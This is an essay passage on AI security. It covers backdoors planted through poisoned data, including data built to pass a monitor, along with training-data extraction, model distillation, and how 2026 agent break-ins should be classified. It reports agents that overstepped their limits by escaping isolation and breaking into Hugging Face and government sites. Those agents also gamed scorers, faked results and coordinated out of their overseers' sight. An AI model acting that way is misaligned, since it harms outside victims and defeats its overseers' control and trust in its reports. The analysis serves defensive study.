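But in most of these experiments, the attacker had written the whole fine-tuning set. When the researchers mixed in clean data, success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number, which seems to contradict Souly and colleagues. The results probably differ because this part of the study used no trigger. Clean answers to open-ended questions counteract a model's general fondness for the target, whereas clean text without a trigger doesn't train the model on what should follow one.

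*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reports that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. The researchers instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all for prompts from a user called Michael. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for the other prompts they tried.

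They suggest a regression model as a possible explanation, and a simple version gives the idea. Let a be how strongly the student links German with the task of listing numbers, and t how strongly it links German with the name Michael. The poisoned lists always combine the two, so they show only that a + t should be about 1. A penalty on large values, which is common in training, decides the split. With 1,000 poisoned lists and a heavier penalty on t, training might minimise

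1000(1 − a − t)² + a² + 9t²

The sum is smallest at about a = 0.9 and t = 0.1. If someone then says "Michael here, tell me a story", only t applies, which is too small to produce German, so the student replies in English. A thousand clean lists, which have the task but neither Michael nor German, add 1000a² to the sum. This pushes a close to zero and raises t to 0.98.

The main experiments used small models, and the attack needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. Still, the result undermines the obvious safety check of training a test model on a suspicious dataset to see if anything goes wrong. The dataset may pass that test and still create a backdoor once the developer mixes it with the rest of the training data.

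Attackers can also automate the search for data that passes screening. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave a Claude model a monitor to practise against. After enough attempts, Claude wrote data that passed the monitor and made a small research model misbehave.

### Backdoors that no test can find

If screening the data isn't enough, a developer can inspect the finished model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that inspection can fail too, at least when the attacker trains the model.

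In one example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests it on past applications and finds it accurate. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves it. The firm can sell this service to applicants.

The paper has two main constructions. The first uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The firm adds a signature checker to the classifier. If certain digits of an application form a valid signature of the rest, the checker overrides the classifier's decision and approves the loan. Finding such an application without the key would mean forging a signature, so no feasible amount of testing will reveal a difference between the altered classifier and the original. This works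 for any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of cryptography relies on them. However, someone who examines the network's parameters might notice the checker.

The second construction withstands even that inspection, but only for certain simple networks. One of them classifies an application x by the sign of a sum of cosines:

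h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

The numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ are supposed to be random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest firm picks each gᵢ so that, for a secret key k, gᵢ · k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an application then shifts every cosine by half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, the sum changes sign, which turns a refusal into an approval.

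Even with all the parameters and training data, the bank could not tell these gᵢ from honestly generated ones without solving a problem as hard as certain lattice problems, which cryptographers consider hard enough to build encryption on. The firm could even prove that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data, because it tampered only with the random numbers. To prevent this, the bank would have to supply those numbers itself or make the firm prove that they were random.

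The theorem covers networks whose first layer stays random, whereas developers of modern networks train every layer. The theorem therefore does not show that today's language models contain undetectable backdoors, or that someone could plant one that survives a full inspection. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that averaging the classifier's answers over noisy copies of the input, much like randomised smoothing for pictures, can block even an undetectable backdoor if the alterations are small enough.

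The theorem does rule out a general test that would clear any model from an untrusted trainer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that it doesn't apply equally to poisoned web pages, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. A poisoner depends on the victim's training program to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. If the rule is too hard for the program to learn, the attack fails. If the program can learn it from the attacker's labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same program and learn it too.

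The proof covers attackers who convey the rule only through the labels of their examples, and it assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger. For a developer who doesn't know there is a backdoor, finding the first example of the trigger is the hard part.

### Stealing the file

Secrecy is the other half of the problem, and part of it is conventional cybersecurity. A trained model is a file. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap USB stick. Copying that file from a company's server is the same kind of theft as copying a customer database, and the same defences apply: few people with access, encryption, and alarms for large outgoing transfers.

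Someone who steals a model can run it without the company's restrictions, and the company can't withdraw or update the stolen copy. The thief can also study the model's internals, which makes it much easier to design inputs that fool the original.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues distinguish reading an asset directly from inferring its contents by watching how a system uses it. An attacker can infer a good deal about a learned system this way, because its ordinary answers carry information about its training data and parameters.

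### Recovering training data from answers

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a book they could recover from commercial chatbots. They gave each model the opening of the book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. They counted only long passages nearly identical to the original.

The researchers recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 just by asking the models questions. They didn't need any trick to get past a refusal, and they never touched the companies' servers or training files.

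That book is close to a worst case, because copies and quotations of it are all over the internet. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less of the text. A private letter that appears once in the training data would probably be even harder to extract. The tests date from August and September 2025, and companies have since replaced the models tested.

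A match doesn't always prove a leak, since a good model can guess predictable text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier test, which searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given quotation. The test found a prompt for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also found one for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

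They therefore compare each suspected leak with similar text that the model can't have seen. If the model gives k out of N comparison texts at least as high a probability as the suspect text, then

p = (k + 1)/(N + 1)

With 999 comparison texts and k = 4, p is 0.005, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In a test on Wikipedia, the open model OLMo 2 32B correctly continued 7.54% of passages from its training data for ten tokens. It did the same for 1.84% of passages it had never seen, so about 24% of the apparent leaks were probably good guesses. Guessing can't explain the Harry Potter result, because three quarters of a novel is too much text to guess correctly.

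### Copying a model through its answers

The stop-sign program shows how answers can give away the model itself. In its original form it has three unknown parameters, w₁, w₂ and b. If it reports its probability p, anyone can recover the score, because

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁r + w₂c + b

An outsider who can choose the measurements can copy the program exactly by asking three ordinary questions. Asking about an object with r = 0 and c = 0 gives b, r = 1 and c = 0 gives w₁ + b, and r = 0 and c = 1 gives w₂ + b.

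Nobody can solve a large language model this way, but a competitor can collect many of its answers and train another model to imitate them. This technique, called distillation, is standard and legitimate, and AI companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a per-user limit would not have stopped it.

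The US government made a similar accusation in September. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) names six Chinese companies and describes how they spread their requests over many providers and resellers to avoid detection.

These figures measure traffic, not how much of Claude's ability the copies acquired. They also come from a company with a commercial interest in the matter, and so does the most recent measurement of a defence. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports a reduction of around 90 to 99% in harvested data. Anthropic calls this early evidence, and the copiers may adapt.

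The fake accounts are a conventional security problem, but the copying isn't, because the company is sending each answer to a user its system has accepted, and answering questions is the service it sells.

### Which controls carry over

| Problem | Conventional controls that help | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Access control, encryption, monitoring of transfers | Little that is specific to AI |
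| Poisoned data | Signatures, records of origin, access control on datasets | Poison from a source the developer accepts |
| A dishonest trainer | Contracts, proof that the agreed program ran | Tampering with the random numbers |
| Leaked training data | Access control on the original files | What the model has memorised |
| Copying through answers | Identity checks, usage limits | Many accounts that each look normal |

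A valid signature on a dataset shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this file and that nobody has altered it since. This stops an attacker from swapping the file on its way to the developer, but it doesn't show what the file will do. The same is true of software, since the malicious SolarWinds update was correctly signed.

A customer who is suspicious of signed software can examine the code, but an expert who reads every line of a signed dataset may still miss the poisoning. The signer may have collected the poisoned pages in good faith and may have no way to know whether the file will cause harm, because the same file can be harmless in one training mix and create a backdoor in another, as in the experiment with Michael.

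Records of where data came from are more useful after something has gone wrong. If a developer learns that a website was compromised in March, the records show which datasets include its pages and which models trained on them. Deleting the pages doesn't repair those models. The developer has to retrain them without the pages, which can be very expensive for a large model, or train them further on clean data and test whether the unwanted behaviour has gone.

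Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of origin with checks on the dataset as a whole and audits of the trained model. In their tests, audits sometimes detected tampering with a model, but were less effective when the behaviour appeared only in response to a trigger.

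## Agents: harm without an outside attacker

Attackers put stickers on road signs, inject instructions and poison data to make AI systems misbehave. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers even though no outsider had tricked them and the companies running them had not intended it. Cybersecurity and AI security both usually assume an adversary, so it isn't obvious whether either covers these cases.

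### Safety, security and intent

People usually separate safety from security by intent. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define AI safety as avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes", even when a system's inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain. They define AI security as withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operation, so that it keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability. Not everyone follows this usage. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, for example, counts malicious use of AI as a safety matter.

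Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message that might change in transit. In a simple version, the message is 417, and the sender adds a check digit, the last digit of the sum 4 + 1 + 7 = 12. If noise on the line turns 417 into 457, the digits add up to 16, so the receiver expects a check digit of 6, sees 2, and notices the error. But someone who deliberately changes 417 to 917 can also change the check digit to 7. To prevent that, the sender needs a code that nobody can compute without a secret key.

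Noise doesn't look for a way past the check digit, but an attacker does.

Agents are hard to place in this scheme. Lin and colleagues treat misaligned objectives, where a system pursues something other than what people want, as a safety problem, but they list malicious insiders among security's adversaries. An agent that uses its access to break into other computers has misaligned objectives and also behaves a lot like a malicious insider.

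### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and tried to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. Some got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

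Most of the trouble began with tasks the agents could not solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

Many agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to reject it because of how they had found it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were found, so the break-in gained them nothing.

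The agents' reasoning also shows they recognised the attack as outside their task. One described it as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated, then took a different agent's "GO" post on the board as permission. A few refused to take part.

The evidence about what the agents did is fairly strong, because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and most of the messages. It is weaker on why they did it. There was far too much text for three people to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine, and the questions they agreed on with the company did not include how training had produced the behaviour.

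### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder behaviour by the company's Claude models. It has four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
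- using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's own tool for fetching web pages

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," it wrote, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the impact to be minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot easily check that judgement. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company also cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

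### Who was the attacker?

To Hugging Face, the July incident looked like an ordinary cyberattack. Intruders used exposed credentials and software flaws to reach private data, and the company had to shut them out whether or not a person was directing them.

By Lin and colleagues' definitions, however, it is hard to find an adversary. Their examples of adversaries are hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders, all people or groups of people. AI security, in the sense of protecting learned systems from manipulation, doesn't fit well either. The agents influenced one another, but no outsider manipulated them, and the computers they broke into were conventional targets.

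One solution is to attribute the intent to the agents themselves, which selected a target, worked out how to reach it and acknowledged that they lacked permission. But a model's written reasoning may not show what caused its behaviour, and people disagree about whether software can intend anything.

When choosing defences, it is more useful to ask whether the source of the harm adapts to them, as the person who altered the check digit did. The agents clearly adapted. In early July, OpenAI's security team closed one of their routes and, as a side effect of its repairs, erased an earlier message board. Within days, agents had built another board and got back onto the internet. Whatever their intentions, containing them required defences designed for attackers.

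In the October cases, the answer depends on the action. Running commands on someone else's server through a software flaw is a breach, whoever does it. The false tip probably breached nothing, since police tip forms are open to the public, but it gave detectives false information. Claude used the link shorteners to get around a limit in Anthropic's own tool, so Anthropic was both the operator and the party whose rule Claude broke.

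### Three answers and their consequences

People have described such events as safety failures, security incidents and the result of carelessness by whoever runs the agents. All three descriptions can be true of the same event, but they lead to different reports, responses and lawsuits.

| | Safety failure | Security incident with the agent as insider | Negligence by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
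| **Reporting** | An explanation of the cause, so that other developers can learn from it | A quick warning to the victim, even before anyone knows the cause | An account of what the operator knew and when |
| **Response** | Change the training or the task | Stop the agents, revoke their credentials, save the logs | Add the precautions that were missing |
| **Liability** | Unclear, since accidents can happen without anyone being at fault | Falls on people or companies, since nobody can sue or jail an agent | Falls on the operator if reasonable care would have prevented the harm |

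#### A safety failure

The best explanation for why the agents acted as they did is OpenAI's finding that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced it. OpenAI is now trying to train its models to recognise a broken task and stop. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers.

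But finding the cause takes weeks, and a company with intruders in its servers can't wait that long. Calling the event an accident also draws attention to the model and away from the people who decided how to test it.

#### A security incident

Several US states described the event in security terms. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation into a "data breach" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states called the event a "security breach" (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

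The dates support treating it this way at first. The agents broke in on July 11, and Hugging Face locked out the last of them on July 13 and made the intrusion public on July 16. By OpenAI's account, its own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and a day later its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face and notified the company. California's lawyers, however, write that OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In both accounts, Hugging Face had locked out the agents before OpenAI knew about the intrusion.

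Under a rule OpenAI has since adopted, staff are expected to pause an agent's activity when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule suits a security incident because staff don't have to understand the agent's behaviour before they pause it.

#### Negligence

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He argues that talk of rogue AI hides this simpler explanation. He also writes that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

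The argument resembles a negligence claim, but the suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Under a rule of thumb from a 1947 American court case, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

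B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If monitoring costs $1 million and would prevent a 5% chance of a $50 million loss, the expected loss is $2.5 million, and a careful company would pay for the monitoring.

OpenAI's account helps California here. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. That makes P look high. The company already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, so B was only the cost of running them on these tests too. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitors available in July may have performed worse, since OpenAI later improved its methods with the incident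 in mind.

In OpenAI's defence, the agents used flaws that nobody knew about. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That is a fair objection to California's choice of defendant, but it doesn't make the attack harder to foresee.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other break-ins in which operator error was more obvious. Claude was told during the tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the system and left it connected to the internet. Claude attacked real computers while trying to solve the exercises. Yet when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Fixing the configuration would have prevented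 the harm without correcting the model's behaviour.

The operator of an AI agent isn't always its developer. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on when it tested Mythos 5, as was then its normal practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. A law that held only the operator responsible would place all the blame on the institute and none on the company that trained the model.

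### How far an agent resembles an employee

Security teams have long protected organisations from their own staff, who already have passwords and know where things are. AI companies have begun to describe their models in similar terms. In one risk report, Anthropic considers a model that uses its access within an organisation to exploit or tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field should work on. Detailed permissions for agents ranked third in importance, and studying how AI systems could attack the infrastructure that hosts them ranked fifth in cost-effectiveness. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell related services.

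#### What carries over

The cybersecurity principle of **limited access** applies well to agents. An agent that has to install a few programs doesn't need a route to the open internet, just as an accountant doesn't need the keys to the server room. In July, the agents reached the internet through a shared service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. That service was online, so the limit on the agents' access depended on the service's security.

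**Approval** also works for agents if it is fast enough. A manager can sign off on a large payment, but no manager can review every action of a thousand agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier, now in use, that looks for attempts to escape a test. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

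**Logs** of agents' actions are in one way better than logs of employees' actions, because they can include the agent's written reasoning. But the agents in July tried hard to falsify their records, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained some faked results. The ones they found were small, obvious tests. Staff usually aren't allowed to edit the logs of their own actions, and that rule applies at least as strongly to agents.

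Reading the logs is a bigger problem. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and found three. It later found a fourth in a set that the search had missed, and widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them. No human team could have read that many, but a model that reviews the work of a closely related model is not a fully independent auditor.

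#### What doesn't carry over

A motive, such as debts, a grudge or a buyer for stolen files, is a common clue that an employee is dishonest. The agents in July were trying to pass a test and had no such motive, so their operator would have learned more by checking which tasks were impossible than by looking for signs of disloyalty.

Vetting an agent is also less informative than vetting a person, because a model that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. An employee's honesty rarely depends so heavily on the instructions they are given.

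**Deterrence** works on employees because they fear dismissal or prison. An agent has no career or freedom to lose, and the nearest equivalent in July was a failing score. The test's instructions warned that any method except the intended one would fail, but many agents looked for ways to make a forbidden method look like the permitted one. Some took risks that would probably ruin their own score to get information for the others. Penalties can still deter the company that runs the agents, which is one argument for making it liable.

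Using many copies of the same model weakens protections that depend on people being different. A dishonest employee who wants help has to approach colleagues, any of whom might refuse or report it. During the attack on Hugging Face, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in. Agents mostly found the board while looking for ways to cheat, so these 533 were not a random sample, and the great majority of agents in the test never used the board.

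Running more agents raises the risk even if they don't cooperate. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. The real figure would be lower because copies tend to try the same things, but if the agents share a message board, one agent's discovery is available to all the rest.

The same similarity undermines the rule that two people must approve a risky action. If each of two employees would wrongly approve a request 10% of the time, and they decide independently, both will approve it 1% of the time. Two copies of a model may make the same mistake, which would leave the figure at 10%. A person or a differently trained model makes a better second approver, though a different model is no guarantee. For example, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol joined the July attack, which another OpenAI model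 had started.

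## Whether AI security is a separate field or a branch of cybersecurity

Companies can give the work of protecting AI systems to one profession or divide it between two. The choice affects who tests an AI product, who receives reports about its flaws and which standards it must meet. Before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, one team at OpenAI had seen warning signs that the leaders handling a security problem did not understand.

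### The case for a separate field

The argument for a separate field can be put as four claims and a conclusion:

1. The flaws peculiar to learned systems are not coding mistakes.
2. Nobody can patch them.
3. Nobody can specify the correct output for every input, so no test can show that a system is free of them.
4. Finding them takes skills that most cybersecurity specialists lack.
5. So AI security needs its own specialists and institutions.

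Some researchers have proposed separate centres for coordinating reports of AI flaws, and others want separate bug bounties with their own rules. Some also worry that making AI security a branch of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on the work while AI is changing so quickly.

### The case for a branch

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) describe and reject that view in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. They want AI red-teaming, in which people attack an AI system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, to become a specialised part of cybersecurity red-teaming. Nearly all of them work at Carnegie Mellon University, several at the institute that houses CERT/CC, so they have some stake in the existing institutions.

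People who consider AI security a branch of cybersecurity argue mainly that attackers take the easiest way in, whether or not it leads through a model. Chatbots, driverless cars and agents all consist of models inside many layers of ordinary software. A team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, therefore isn't testing the system the way an attacker would.

Suppose an intruder wants a company's customer records. A stolen password costs $500, and developing a prompt injection that makes the company's AI assistant hand over the records costs $5,000. The intruder will buy the password, so spending more on protecting the assistant won't make the records safer. If the company adds a second login step that raises the cost of the password route to $20,000, prompt injection becomes the cheaper attack.

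Someone has to compare how difficult the two kinds of attack would be, which takes knowledge of both and is a good argument for joint teams. It doesn't show that the same person must be able to carry out both attacks, and sometimes only one is realistic. A prankster who wants cars to miss one particular stop sign will probably find it much easier to put stickers on the sign than to break into the cars.

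Sinha and colleagues also point out that people in cybersecurity have spent decades working out how testers and companies should deal with each other, including what testers may access and when they may publish. AI testing often lacks such procedures. In one case, researchers told OpenAI about a flaw that let people extract training data from its models. OpenAI fixed it, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Better coordination might have prevented this.

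Finally, they argue that cybersecurity has absorbed new technologies before, including the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices. That precedent offers limited support, because those technologies still ran conventional software, whose rules people wrote, whereas AI models learn much of what they do from data.

### Three properties of AI systems

Sinha and colleagues don't claim that AI is just more software. They name three properties that set it apart.

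**Domain** refers to the tasks AI performs. AI has developed most in tasks that conventional software struggled with, such as recognising objects, translating and operating machines. Testers need tools for those tasks. Driverless cars, for example, led to simulators that estimate the risk of a collision after a cyberattack.

**Emergence** means that models succeed and fail in ways people do not predict. A few training examples may cause a failure that appears only much later and in rare situations. Conventional flaws more often come from an isolated mistake, such as a missing check on an input.

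**Opacity** means that it is hard to find out why a model failed. Sinha and colleagues concede that software can be opaque too, for instance when a company keeps its source code secret. But that company's programmers can still read the code, whereas the developers of a learned system have no readable rule to consult.

Whether AI security is a separate field depends more on AI's opacity and emergent behavior than on its domain. Cybersecurity specialists already work in domains as different as banking and power stations, and they can learn another. Adjusting to a system whose makers can't explain its mistakes is harder.

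### Coding mistakes and missing specifications

Both AI systems and conventional ones can be vulnerable without a coding mistake, so this doesn't separate AI from the rest of cybersecurity. Stickers can fool a neural network that has no mistake in its code, and a router that ships with the password "admin" is vulnerable even if its code is correct.

AI products also have many ordinary software flaws. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) sorts security problems that developers of AI projects reported, and 945 of them concern systems and software. Of these, 229 involve code execution and 182 involve deployment and infrastructure. The largest group, with 325 problems, involves incompatible files and libraries. These mainly risk crashes and instability, so the total of 945 overstates how many problems would help an attacker.

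The claim about specifications is partly true. Testers can still look for violations of a clear rule, such as one against revealing another customer's orders. When a wrong answer is itself the harm, they have to measure how often wrong answers occur. People in cybersecurity have some practice at this, because companies have long judged spam filters and virus scanners by how much they miss.

### Can nobody patch them?

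The claim about patching is harder to dismiss, because no defense yet stops adversarial images or prompt injections as completely as a length check stops a buffer overflow.

Sinha and colleagues reply that cybersecurity has unpatchable flaws of its own, and they give two examples.

The first is **Spectre**, a class of flaws in modern processors. When a program reaches a condition, the processor predicts whether it is true and starts on the work that would follow. It discards the results if the prediction was wrong, but by then the work may have copied some data into the cache, a small memory that the processor can read very quickly. An attacker can cause a wrong prediction that makes the processor briefly use a secret, then time how long different pieces of data take to read and infer the secret from which one arrives unusually fast.

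The second is the **Border Gateway Protocol** (BGP), which networks use to announce which internet addresses they can reach. The original design has no way to check these announcements. If one network correctly announces a block of 65,536 addresses and another falsely announces 256 of them, routers follow the more specific announcement and send traffic for those 256 addresses to the wrong network. Too much of the internet depends on BGP for anyone to replace it.

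In both cases, the industry blocks the exploits it knows about, makes attacks harder to carry out and adds other layers of protection. Security agencies give much the same advice about language models.

Spectre is a closer parallel to AI than BGP is, because Spectre and prompt injection both come from the feature that makes the product useful. Engineers could largely remove Spectre by stopping processors from running instructions speculatively, but the processors would become much slower. A company can likewise remove the risk of prompt injection by not using a language model. BGP's problem has more to do with adoption, since engineers have designed ways to sign and check routes but need tens of thousands of networks to use them. Learned systems have no comparable fix ready to adopt.

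The examples show that a flaw can be unpatchable and still belong to cybersecurity, but they don't show that such flaws are as common in conventional systems as in AI systems. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that most conventional flaws have workable fixes. Adversarial examples and prompt injection normally have no complete fix.

In practice, the difference is smaller, because many owners don't install available patches. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), a summary of Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The owner of an unpatched server and the owner of a chatbot both rely on protections around something they know to be weak, but the server's owner can usually remove the weakness by installing the patch.

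Sinha and colleagues suggest treating an unpatchable AI flaw as a class and each concrete case of it as a separate vulnerability. This is close to what CERT/CC's analysts wanted for the flaw in gradient descent, and it lets companies fix and report individual cases while the general problem remains.

### What each group of testers leaves out

Some evidence supports the claim about skills. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* describes cyber red-teamers as people with offensive hacking skills who try to get unauthorised access to a specific target. It describes the meaning of "AI red team" as less clear.

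Sinha and colleagues cite a 2025 review, which several of them helped to write, of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. The review compared which stages of a test each paper mentioned:

| | AI red-team papers (99) | Cyber red-team papers (69) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on an AI component | All | None |
| Agreeing on scope and rules beforehand | None | Some |
| Scanning for ways in | None | Some |
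| Analysing conventional vulnerabilities | None | Some |
| Exploiting conventional vulnerabilities | None | Some |

The division is very clean, but part of it comes from how the review sorted the papers, since a paper about AI red-teaming almost by definition describes an attack on an AI component. Published papers are also a poor guide to what companies' own testers do. The two kinds of work can be combined, as Keen Lab showed in 2019 when it hacked a Tesla and fooled its neural networks in a single project.

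The gaps in AI testing are the more surprising result, because AI red teams could have examined the surrounding software and apparently didn't. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) similarly argues that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and has narrowed, for generative AI, to a search for flaws in individual models.

Testing each part separately also misses attacks that cross from one to the other. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues consider conventional and AI-based vulnerabilities distinct but often connected. In their example, an attacker uses a conventional code injection to change a model's input, which makes a prompt injection possible and affects other agents further along.

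CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also wants to keep AI security and cybersecurity together. Its *AI Red Teaming* treats AI red teaming as part of the testing and evaluation that people have used to make software safer for more than four decades, and urges AI evaluators not to recreate methods that already exist.

AI security and cybersecurity require different skills, but that alone doesn't make AI security a separate field. Cryptographers need mathematics that most network specialists never learn, yet cryptography is still part of cybersecurity.

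### Phishing passes the same test

The conclusion would not follow even if all four claims were true, because they also hold for phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into revealing a password or sending money. A payroll clerk's trust in a caller is not a coding mistake, and nobody can patch it or specify the right response to every phone call. Understanding why people fall for such tricks takes psychology more than programming. Yet security departments routinely deal with phishing, because intruders use it.

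A better reason for a separate field would be a goal that cybersecurity doesn't share. Sinha and colleagues mention candidates such as protecting users' mental health and preventing chatbots from helping people make biological weapons. They recommend bringing in psychologists or virologists to test for these harms. But a chatbot can harm a lonely user without any attacker, which makes that a safety problem, and using one to make weapons is misuse of a model that may be working normally.

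AI security, in the narrower sense of protecting machine-learning systems from manipulation, tampering and theft, is best treated as a branch of cybersecurity. It needs its own methods, as cryptography does, but it defends many of the same organisations against many of the same attackers.

### Real attackers and gradients

How large a branch AI security should be depends partly on what attackers do. In 2022, Giovanni Apruzzese and five co-authors released *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, whose title refers to the calculation behind most adversarial examples. Drawing on three real-world cases, they argued that attackers get past learned systems with simple tactics, and that security teams had therefore given little priority to the defences researchers were proposing.

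Attackers who use simple tactics can still be exploiting learned behaviour. A spammer can misspell "prize" without calculating anything, and the trick works because of what the filter learned.

Four years later, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) still found relatively few documented attacks on AI in operation. It says attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and tampering with suppliers' software because these are cheaper and more reliable. It cites Apruzzese et al. and a 2024 paper for this claim, so the claim does not independently confirm that the pattern has lasted.

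### What happened to AI agents

Newer data come from Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They collected public reports of incidents involving AI agents from January 2025 to October 2026, checked them against more detailed sources, and kept 199 in which an action chosen by the agent caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. The two largest groups look completely different:

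| | Incidents | With an attacker | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in the real world | 72 | 10 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstrations on real products | 89 | 88 | 76 |

The remaining 38 were 28 incidents in companies' own evaluations and 10 attack campaigns described in threat reports.

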